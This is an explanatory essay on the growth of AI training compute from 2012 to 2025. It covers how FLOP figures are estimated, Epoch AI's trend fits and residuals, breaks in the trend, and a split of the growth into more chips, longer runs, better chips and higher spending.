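# Why AI training compute has grown so steadily

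## What training compute is and why its steady growth needs explaining

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Modern models are neural networks, very large collections of adjustable numbers that start out close to random. During training, specialized chips pass text, images or other data through the network, compare its output with the desired one, and adjust the numbers to shrink the error. They repeat this many times, and nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. Between 2012 and 2025, the training compute of the largest models grew about a billionfold. It grew four- or fivefold in a typical year, and on a logarithmic chart the largest models lie close to a straight line.

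The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. A training run is one continuous job that ends in a trained model. Its compute is the number of chips, times the speed each chip sustains, times the duration. For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need about 145 days to perform 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, was roughly that size and produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI).

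By convention, the training compute figure covers only the final run, which produces the released model, and leaves out earlier experiments. The omitted computing can be large, and a lab's total can grow even when its final run shrinks. Epoch AI judged in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Yet projections showed OpenAI's spending on research computing rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

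Developers buy compute because using more of it has produced better models. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. In the usual form, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the error that further training can still reduce, so people in the field think about compute in multiples.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve some of what extra compute does without more operations. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language models was falling about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. Sevilla gave the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The researcher Andrej Karpathy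 guessed that it had cost around $100,000 to train, and he trained an equivalent five years later for about $700. The cost therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, presumably in part because chips got cheaper. Training compute figures don't measure algorithmic progress. A lab that finds a way to halve the operations it needs can train the same model with less compute or use the same compute to train a better one, and the figures record only the compute it uses.

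### Why steady growth makes a straight line

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A logarithmic chart gives every order of magnitude the same height, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows fivefold each year goes 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. On an ordinary chart, it looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. Its base-ten logarithms are 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.1 and 2.8, which rise by 0.7 each year and so form a straight line. If C₀ is the starting amount and g is the yearly growth factor, then the amount after t years is C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ, and therefore log C(t) = log C₀ + t × log g. Any constant percentage growth rate therefore gives a straight line with slope log g, and faster growth gives a steeper line.

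Comparing growth factors directly can mislead. In the 2024 interview, Sevilla said that training hardware had become about 35% more efficient each year while training compute grew 4× a year, and he called the second figure five times the first. Filan divided one by the other and got twelve. Sevilla instead counted in orders of magnitude per year, which makes 4× equal to 0.6 and 35% a little over 0.12. By that measure, better hardware accounts for about a fifth of the growth in training compute.

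Four well-known models from the table of notable models that Epoch AI publishes give a feel for the real numbers.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Base-ten logarithm | Yearly growth since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7×10¹⁷ | 17.7 | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1×10²³ | 23.5 | 5.8× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 25.3 | 4.5× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 26.7 | 3.9× |

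Training compute grew by an average of 5.1× a year between the first and last of these models. However, picking famous models with hindsight makes the growth look steadier than it was, and even among these models the yearly growth rate gradually falls.

### The headline rates

Epoch AI bases its own growth rates on many more models, and the rates vary depending on which models are included. It counts a model as notable if it improved on the best result on a recognized benchmark, received more than 1,000 citations, was widely used or was historically important. For notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives a headline growth rate of 4.4× a year. Its regression table for the same chart lists 4.7×, based on 428 models, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3× to 5.2×.

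Epoch AI's database defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when it was released. For language models, Epoch's dashboard narrows this to the top five. Epoch's *Trends in AI*, as updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. Epoch's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the annual growth rate.

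The gap between 4.4× and 5× growth a year matters because it compounds. Over ten years, the lower rate multiplies compute by 2.7 million and the higher one by 9.8 million.

AI models in general don't follow a steady trend either. In the regression on notable models, time accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Google DeepMind's weather model FGN, from June 2025, took about 10²² FLOP, while Grok 4, released a month later, took about 50,000 times as much. Growth looks regular at the upper edge, among the models trained with the most compute. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and projected forward at 4× and at 5× a year. The two rates gave 1×10²⁵ and 3×10²⁵ FLOP for the date of GPT-4's release, and 4×10²⁵ and 8×10²⁵ for that of Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch estimates that the actual models took 2×10²⁵ and 5×10²⁵, which is inside the range both times.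 However, this check was made after the fact, and the growth rates were fitted partly to the models they were supposed to predict. With only data from before GPT-3, the same analysis found rates from about 3× to 7× a year, depending on the sample.

### Why the regularity is odd

Small purchases by thousands of independent buyers can be expected to add up to a smooth total, because the variations between them cancel out. Frontier AI has far fewer buyers. Epoch AI lists five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Each occasionally decides whether to start a training run that will occupy a large part of its computers for months.

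Those decisions produce large, uneven jumps. OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5 broke the pattern. Another hundredfold increase would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that this would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and called that "pretty irresponsible".

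Other firms moved just as unevenly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took only about 1.6 times the compute of the two-year-old GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimates. A week earlier, xAI had released Grok 3, which used roughly ten times as much compute as Claude. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) noted that Grok 3 was roughly on a 4.5× trend, while the other companies seemed to have no model in lasting use with much more compute than GPT-4. Most of the industry was well below the trend during this period, and the trend continued because xAI, a newcomer, had chosen to train a very large model.

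The inputs to training compute also grow in jumps, which makes its steady growth hard to predict from them. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. Performance per dollar of chip spending barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate purchases. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

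A 2021 story by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo came very close to the size of the largest model of 2024. Filan found this "kind of freaky" and asked Sevilla about the growth in compute, "why is it so regular?" Sevilla replied that the question "keeps me awake at night". Sevilla said that better hardware contributes a little, longer runs and lower-precision number formats a little more, and that the largest factor by far is companies spending more money. Sevilla recognized that this leaves unexplained why companies raise their spending at a rate that yields smooth growth. Sevilla claimed no authority on that point and offered "some guesses" about how labs choose the size of their next run.

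### Rate and regularity

The exchange runs into a distinction that discussions of the trend often blur. One can write the compute of a frontier model released at time t as

log C(t) = a + b × t + e(t)

where a is the starting level, b is the slope of the fitted line and e(t) is the residual, the distance between one model and the line. To ask what sets the rate is to ask why b is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and not 0.3 or 1. To ask about regularity is to ask why the residuals stay small and why b itself does not change much from one period to the next.

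The speed and steadiness of growth can vary independently. If compute grows fivefold every year for four years in one field, and in another stands still in odd years and grows 25-fold in even ones, both end 625 times higher and have the same average growth rate. But the second field falls far behind the first in every odd year. A third field where compute grows by 50% each year is as steady as the first, but its compute increases only about fivefold over the four years.

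Likewise, a cause can explain the rate of growth without explaining its steadiness, or the reverse. A surge of investor enthusiasm could lift average growth to 5× a year but still arrive in bursts, which would make the steadiness harder to explain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the fivefold growth would slow substantially without continued investment, but this warning concerns the rate and doesn't imply that the money should come evenly. If nobody can build a data center in less than two years, no firm can leap far ahead of the rest, which helps keep growth close to its trend. But the two-year wait doesn't determine the rate, since firms could double their capacity each time or multiply it by fifty.

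An explanation of this regularity must therefore identify either what keeps developers from getting far ahead of the trend or what puts the leading group at a disadvantage if it falls behind. Saying that companies are spending more, though true, identifies neither.

The main candidates are these:

- Budgets: developers spend more every year, and Epoch AI puts the growth in training costs at 3.5× annually.
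- Better chips and longer runs: chip speed contributes a factor of about 1.4 a year and training time about 1.5, alongside 1.7 for the number of chips, in a breakdown by Epoch AI.
- Chip supply: manufacturers can expand output only so fast, although the top labs use a minority of the world's AI compute and so, as Epoch AI points out, can for now grow faster than the total.
- Construction times: bigger projects take longer, by about a year for every tenfold increase in scale on the best guess of Epoch AI.
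- Labs' choices about run size: developers may prefer moderate steps, because a huge run can fail and because waiting makes the same run cheaper.
- The small number of developers: a few rivals who watch one another may keep to a common pace, and when one pauses another can set the next record.

Each candidate explanation must imply how much yearly growth in training compute it would produce on its own, and how far it would allow a single model to deviate from the trend.

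## Measuring the trend and checking how smooth it is

Testing those explanations requires measuring the slope of the trend line and the typical size of the residuals, and both depend on estimates of training compute. A few developers publish the compute of a training run, many more publish enough detail for outsiders to work it out, and the leading companies now publish almost nothing. As a result, some points on a chart of training compute are nearly exact and others could be wrong by a factor of ten, even though they look alike.

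How much an error matters depends on its pattern. If every estimate were double the true value, the trend line would move up but keep its slope. Errors that vary at random from model to model scatter the points and make growth look rougher than it was. An error that drifts over the years matters more because it changes the slope. If estimates went from exact to ten times too high over a decade, real growth of 4× a year would look like 5×.

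### Counting the operations in two ways

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, describes two main methods. One counts operations from the size of the model and the amount of data. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its adjustable numbers go by the name of parameters. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, hence 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which brings the total to 6. For N parameters and D tokens, the compute is therefore

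C ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so its 3.1×10²³ FLOP correspond to about 300 billion tokens. For some newer models, which process each token with only part of the network, N is the number of parameters used per token.

The other method multiplies the number of chips, their sustained speed and the training time, as in the earlier example of 100,000 chips. Sustained speed is peak speed times utilization, the fraction of the peak that the chips reach in practice. Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they wait for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI says utilization is usually 30–50% for large runs. It prefers to count operations where it can, because a hardware estimate generally involves a guess about utilization.

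AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, illustrates both methods. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated its training compute in *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis for OpenAI. Training made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, and each image took about 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs. Counting each pair as 2 operations and multiplying by 3 to include the adjustment step gives roughly 4.7×10¹⁷ FLOP. The network trained for five to six days on two gaming chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58×10¹² FLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 33%, the chips would have performed 5.0×10¹⁷ FLOP, 6% more than the operation count.

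Amodei and Hernandez published both figures for four other systems as well.

| System | Counting operations (FLOP) | Hardware and time (FLOP) | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.7×10¹⁷ | 5.0×10¹⁷ | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq | 7.3×10¹⁸ | 8.1×10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| VGG | 8.5×10¹⁸ | 1.0×10¹⁹ | 1.2 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2.6×10¹⁹ | 2.1×10¹⁹ | 0.8 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9×10²¹ | 2.8×10²¹ | 1.5 |

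The methods differ by at most about 50% here, which is within the factor of 2 to 3 that OpenAI aimed for. Different analysts can still get very different figures for the same model. Epoch AI lists the translation system Seq2Seq at 5.6×10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly eight times OpenAI's count. A gap that large is more likely to come from counting different things as part of the training run than from faulty arithmetic.

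### Estimating models that their makers keep secret

OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4. The outlet Transformer cites leaked data, analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that put the run at around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At one-third utilization, 25,000 of them would perform 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Raising utilization from 30% to 50% increases the result only from 1.9×10²⁵ to 3.2×10²⁵ FLOP, so the estimate is about as reliable as the leaked data.

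Sevilla told Filan that Epoch AI had no published or leaked compute figure for Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, so it made two estimates. For the first, the team guessed how many of its own chips Google had used and for how long. For the second, it estimated how much compute a model would need to match Gemini Ultra's published scores on standard tests. The results were similar, and Epoch AI settled on 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Sevilla nevertheless said that the figure "could be off by a factor of five", so the true value could be anywhere from 1×10²⁵, half of GPT-4's figure, to 2.5×10²⁶.

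Epoch AI estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across all the tests. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of known models one at a time and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6×10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0×10²⁴.

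This method tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, because algorithmic progress lets them score higher on the same compute than the older models used to fit the curve. For that reason, Epoch AI declined to infer a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also gave none for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which score higher than their training compute would suggest because they work through long chains of intermediate steps when answering.

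Epoch AI grades its entries by confidence. "Confident" means a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the truth, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is its example of a Speculative entry. The grade refers to the least certain of three fields (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure can be more certain than the grade suggests. Still, some ranges are wide, such as Epoch AI's estimate of $5 million to $51 million for the computing cost of Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

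Epoch AI has also published conflicting figures for the same large models. In the table behind its trend chart, it puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 3 at 3.5×10²⁶. In a separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it puts them at 6.4×10²⁵ and 4.6×10²⁶. Grok 3 used less than twice as much training compute as GPT-4.5 according to the first pair of figures, and about seven times as much according to the second.

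### Fitting the line

A regression finds the starting level and slope that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Before fitting, the analyst chooses which models to include and what date to give each one, and the result depends heavily on both choices.

Epoch AI dates a model by its public release, because outsiders seldom know when training began. Sevilla acknowledged to Filan that a company can therefore shift a model's point on the graph by announcing it a month earlier or later. At 5× a year, the trend line rises 14% a month, so the effect is small. Sevilla also thought the models companies are training or testing internally could be two to four times larger than the public ones.

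A constant delay between training and release shifts the trend line sideways without changing its slope, but a lengthening delay makes the slope shallower. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the five largest language models at any time have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If the gap between the start of training and release grew from three months to nine over six years, true growth of 5× a year, measured from start to start, would appear as 4.4× when measured by release date.

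The choice of models matters more. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI fitted the same database in several ways and got these results.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
| Top 10 at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
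| Top 10 at release | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top 10 language models at release | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The 9.5× annual rate for language models is high because early language models were trained with far less compute than image or game-playing systems. The largest language models caught up with the rest of the field around 2020, and after that their training compute grew about 5× a year.

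Using the top 5 or top 20 models instead of the top 10 keeps the slope between 5.2× and 5.4× a year. The result depends more on whether a ranking is used at all. Earlier work by the Epoch AI team defined large models as those at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of their time, on a logarithmic scale. Applied to the 2024 data, that definition gives growth of 3.7× a year, compared with 5.3× for the top 10. Compounded from 2010 to 2024, the two rates produce totals that differ by a factor of more than 100.

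The intervals in the table measure uncertainty about the average slope, and they shrink as the number of models grows. They are a poor guide to how close any one model lies to the line. They are also somewhat too narrow, because the fit treats models as independent when many are not. Epoch AI includes a pretrained model's compute in the total for any model built on it. Google trained PaLM, a large language model, with about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, and in the following months developed Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM from it. All four appear in the table with nearly the same compute, though Google did only one huge training run.

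### How far the models lie from it

R², a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation in log compute that the trend line accounts for. It measures smoothness poorly because it depends on how long the trend has been running. If models scatter by the same amount around a line for two years and for twelve, the longer series has a much higher R² because compute grew more over twelve years than over two. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone models dating back to 1952. Its fit to all models from 2010 to 2022 has an R² of 0.70, compared with 0.33 for 2016 to 2022 alone.

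The residuals are more informative. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis reports a mean squared error from tenfold cross-validation, which fits the line to nine tenths of the models, measures how far the remaining tenth lies from it, and repeats this until every model has been held out once. The error is 3.27 for notable models and 0.53 for the top 10. Judging by the overall spread of the data, these figures must be in squared orders of magnitude. Their square roots give the typical distance from the line, which is 1.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 65) for notable models and 0.73 (a factor of about 5) for the top 10.

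It helps to convert such factors into time. A model that lies r times above a line with yearly growth g is ahead of schedule by

12 × log r / log g months

At a growth rate of 5× a year, a model with three times the trend value is about eight months early, and one with ten times the trend value is about 17 months early. The typical top-10 model is about a year early or late. By the same conversion, the confidence grades correspond to ranges of about 8, 17 and 26 months in either direction.

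Estimation error accounts for part of that year of scatter. The variance of random errors can be subtracted from the total variance of 0.53. If every top-10 estimate were of Confident grade, errors would contribute about 0.08, and the true scatter would still be a factor of 4.7. If every estimate were of Likely grade, errors would contribute 0.37, and the true scatter would shrink to a factor of 2.5, or about seven months. The frontier may therefore have grown somewhat more smoothly than the chart shows, if the errors are random.

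### Breaks in the trend

The growth rate has changed more than once, and analysts have disagreed about when. Amodei and Hernandez looked at 15 systems released after 2012 and found that compute doubled every 3.4 months, or 11.5× a year. They reported a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program DeepMind presented in October 2017. In a 2019 addendum for OpenAI, Girish Sastry and colleagues went back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years until 2012, close to the pace at which chips improved. The booms and busts in AI funding had little visible effect on the compute figures.

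Growth at 11.5× a year soon ended. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov concluded in 2021 that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues instead split the history into three eras. Compute doubled every 21 months up to 2010 and about every 6 months after that. From late 2015, they saw a separate group of large-scale models from big companies, whose compute started two to three orders of magnitude above that of other models and doubled only every 10 months.

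The third era has the weakest evidence. It is based on fewer than 20 models, which the team picked by eye before choosing a statistical threshold to match. They said they were not confident in the distinction.

By 2024, Epoch AI had three times as many estimates and dropped the separate group. It tested four shapes against the data: a straight line, a line with a bend, a line with a sudden jump, and a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. It compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. The straight line scored best for notable models, though not decisively. The line with a bend scored best in 42% of random resamples of the data, so an acceleration remains possible.

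For the top 10, the line with a bend fit better than the straight line in every resample. It scored 21 points better overall, and a difference of 10 counts as very strong evidence. The bend falls around the start of 2018, with an uncertainty of more than a year on either side, and growth after it is 4.2× a year. The hyperbola fit far worse than the straight line. Allowing for the bend barely improves predictions of individual models, with cross-validated error falling only from 0.53 to 0.51, because the change in slope is small compared with the scatter.

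Sevilla and Roldán offered a tentative reason for the slowdown. Before 2018, AI experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could increase training compute quickly by using more of the existing hardware. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters.

The 0.53 and 4.2× figures both exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the recent growth rate to 3.3× a year. Epoch AI said it excluded them because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which is unusual. Removing points far from a line improves its fit, and here the effect is large. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to the record-setting models of 2016 to 2022, removing the two AlphaGo models raised R² from 0.66 to 0.93.

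Estimates for such points can change a lot, as AlphaGo Zero's has. The 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implied that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4×10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5×10²⁰, about 200 times less, presumably because the estimate no longer includes the simulated games. With the new figure, compute grew 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, an ordinary rate of 4.2× a year. By the same figure, GPT-3 used almost 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so Lyzhov's stall between the two disappears.

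However, another stall takes its place. In the current table, the record in late 2016 belongs to GNMT, Google's translation system, with 6.6×10²¹ FLOP. Over the next three years the record rose by only a third, whereas growth of 5× a year would have multiplied it by about 120. Then, between September 2019 and May 2020, it jumped 35-fold with GPT-3. GNMT's figure is uncertain, though. OpenAI arrived at a nearly identical one by multiplying the published run's compute by about 32, the geometric midpoint between 10 and 100, to allow for the commercial version's much larger dataset. With a multiplier of 10, the record would have grown about fourfold in those three years, still far less than 120-fold.

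### How much of the smoothness the method creates

Large deviations from the trend look small on a logarithmic axis. A chart from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP covers 13 orders of magnitude, so a fivefold error takes up about a twentieth of its height. Almost any quantity that grows a billionfold without long reversals looks straight at that scale, and a year's typical deviation is easy to miss. Reading the residuals as factors or months, as above, avoids this problem.

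Choosing only the largest models also makes the trend look smoother. A ranking by compute excludes low points, and a chart of the record so far can never go down. *Frontier training compute* (Poleg) plots such a running maximum from Epoch AI's data. A smaller successor like GPT-5 doesn't show up on this kind of chart. Plotting only the new records smooths the trend further, because it shows the field only just after each advance. For example, Grok 3 is a factor of 1.8 below a line rising from GPT-3 at 5× a year. The day before its release, the record, still held by Gemini Ultra, was a factor of twelve below that line, or about a year and a half behind it.

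A rough calculation suggests how strong this effect could be. Suppose developers released 50 notable models a year and chose each one's size independently, with the spread of a factor of 65 found above. If sizes followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the largest of the 50 would vary a little under half as much as a single model, so it would typically stray from its trend by a factor of about 7. The observed figure for the top 10 is about 5. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and real budgets don't follow a bell curve. Still, selection alone could explain most of the difference in smoothness between the frontier and the rest. Sevilla and colleagues gave a related warning that a few extravagant projects can dominate trends fitted to record-holders.

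Some estimates depend partly on the trend they are supposed to test. When a developer reveals little, Epoch AI may fill in missing details by comparison with typical training runs or with similar models from the same period. For Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, Epoch AI started from the probable size of Anthropic's earlier models, added that a larger model must have taken more compute, and noted that it might be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The resulting estimate of 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP was very unlikely to fall far from the trend line.

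If this habit were creating the regularity, secret models would lie suspiciously close to the trend, and the slope would change if we used only well-documented models. GPT-3 and Grok 3 allow a partial check. GPT-3's size is public, and Epoch AI rates its Grok 3 estimate as high-precision because it draws on the hardware, the training time and xAI's own statements. Growth between the two is 4.4× a year with the lower figure for Grok 3 and 4.7× with the higher, so the growth rate stays about the same without guesses about secret models. The apparent steadiness between them is less certain, because the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the models that best fit the trend in that period, are both inferred. Growth from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, a well-documented Meta model from July 2024, is only 3.2× a year, although Meta may simply have been behind the leaders.

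The general procedure doesn't produce a straight line for every group of models, though. Sevilla and colleagues split their models by field and used the same methods and kind of chart for each. Training compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision models and every 4.8 months for language models, each with a fairly narrow interval. For game-playing systems they found no consistent trend. The 95% interval for the doubling time ran from a negative number, meaning a decline, to 35 months.

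The most serious gap in the data is for recent models. The table behind Epoch AI's trend chart has no Anthropic model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and no closed OpenAI model after GPT-4.5, both from February 2025. Its last Google large language model is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, and the table ends in September 2025. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI could estimate only that they probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The top of the chart is also disputed. Transformer noted in 2025 that some observers credited xAI with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10²⁶.

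In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would have reached 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either the frontier had fallen a year behind that trend line, or someone had trained a larger model without disclosing enough to estimate its compute. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 averaged 4.2× a year. If nobody had trained a larger model by mid-2026, the average up to that date would be 3.4×. Epoch AI's current figure of 5× a year since 2020 can't show which happened, because a six-year average changes slowly when the newest points are missing. Later disclosures would all fall below the line if growth had slowed, and on or above it if larger runs had been kept secret.

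### How much regularity is left

Even quite erratic growth produces a fairly straight chart. A field could average 5× growth a year while its yearly growth varied at random, commonly between 1.6× and 16×, with no tendency to make up for a bad year. A line fitted afterward would still match much of the resulting drift in compute. The mean squared distance from the best-fitting line would be s²T/15, where s is the standard deviation of yearly growth in orders of magnitude and T is the number of years. With s = 0.5 and T = 13, the typical distance is 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3. This is within the range for the real frontier, whose typical distance from its trend line is a factor of 2.5 to 4.7 after allowing for estimation error.

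The chart therefore gives no reason to look for a mechanism that keeps frontier AI on schedule from month to month, or even from year to year. The record barely rose for about three years after GNMT and for 14 months after Gemini Ultra, and both pauses ended in a large jump. Developers might be catching up after a pause, but two cases are too few to distinguish that from luck.

The high average growth rate and its persistence do need explaining. Over the longer periods that researchers have fitted since 2010, frontier compute has grown about 4× to 7× a year, with most of the recent figures near the lower end. This growth has continued across a billionfold increase in scale. A good explanation has to account for that rate. It also has to explain why yearly growth hasn't varied much more widely than in the imaginary field above, while allowing for individual models a year off the trend line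 and for pauses of a year or more.

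## Splitting the growth into more chips, longer runs and better chips

A developer can raise the compute of its next training run by using more chips, using faster chips, running them for longer or keeping them busier. There are no other ways, because

compute = number of chips × speed per chip × training time × utilization

where speed is the advertised peak. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

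log(compute) = log(chips) + log(speed) + log(time) + log(utilization)

The growth rates of the four terms, in orders of magnitude per year, therefore add up to the growth rate of compute. Each term's share of the growth is its rate divided by the total.

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to three of the terms, using models from 2018 onward that ranked in the top 10 by training compute.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of growth |
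|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.23 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.18 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.15 | 27% |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | – | 0.56 | 100% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Among the top five models, the number of chips accounts for a larger share, 48%.

Fitting a line directly to training compute gives 4.17× a year, so the product in the last row is about 13% too low. The shortfall comes from gaps in the data. A developer may name the type of chip but not disclose how many it used or for how long, so each of the three trends is based on a different set of models. If all three were fitted to the same models, their slopes would add up exactly to the slope for compute, because the logarithms add up for each model. When Epoch AI multiplied the three figures together for each model that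 had all of them, the product grew 4.27× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17×.

Rising utilization could also fill the same gap, but it isn't needed to explain these data, because the 4.27× product matches the total without it. Epoch AI has utilization figures for only 22 of the models. Among those, utilization rose about 1.1× a year (90% interval of 1.0× to 1.2×), and multiplying 3.65× by 1.1 gives 4.0×.

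In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) analyzed a dataset of about 500 computing clusters. The performance of the ten leading clusters grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and early 2025, about equally from more chips (1.6×) and faster chips (1.6×). Company-owned clusters grew faster, at 3.0× a year when the team measured each chip by the type of arithmetic it does fastest. Training runs lengthened by about 1.4× a year over the same period. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives growth in training compute of 4.2× a year, which is close to the rate estimated from the models themselves.

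### Dollars and what they buy

Training compute also equals the dollars spent on a run times the number of operations per dollar. This split separates developers' willingness to pay from the chip industry's progress, but it requires defining the cost of a run. A cluster lasts longer than any one training run, so charging its full purchase price to a single model would overstate the model's cost.

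*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates the cost of a training run as the value its hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, and the paper estimates the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 28%, a year. For example, GPT-4's hardware cost an estimated $800 million, or $32,000 for each of the 25,000 chips in the leaked account, including a share of the servers and networking. By the time training began in 2022, the chips were almost two years old and worth about $18,000 each. They lost another 8% of that value over the 95-day run, or about $1,500 per chip and $38 million in all. Electricity brings the total to roughly the $40 million that the paper reports.

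For 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, the method gives cost growth of 2.4× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Using cloud rental prices instead gives 2.5× a year, though it doubles the estimated cost of a typical run. Growth is about 3× a year if models trained on Google's own chips are excluded. Those chips had no market price, so the team had to estimate their cost.

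The purchase price of the hardware grew 2.5× a year, faster than expected. Longer runs should make the cost of a run grow faster than the price of the cluster. Dividing the 2.4× growth in run cost by the 1.2× growth in training time that the team used gives an expected growth in hardware price of 2.0× a year. Cottier and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in which models each analysis included, which also caused the gap between 3.65× and 4.17× above. Pilz and colleagues later found that the hardware cost of leading clusters grew 1.9× a year.

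If compute grew 4.2× a year and its cost grew 2.4×, operations per dollar must have grown 1.75×. That is well above the 1.38× a year that Cottier and colleagues assumed for chips. They noted that their figure covered only 32-bit arithmetic and excluded one-time gains from less precise number formats, which turn out to be large.

Epoch AI's newer figures are more consistent with each other. It now estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49×. Multiplying the two gives 5.2×, close to the 5× growth in compute estimated for frontier language models. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 76% of the growth and better chip performance per dollar for 24%.

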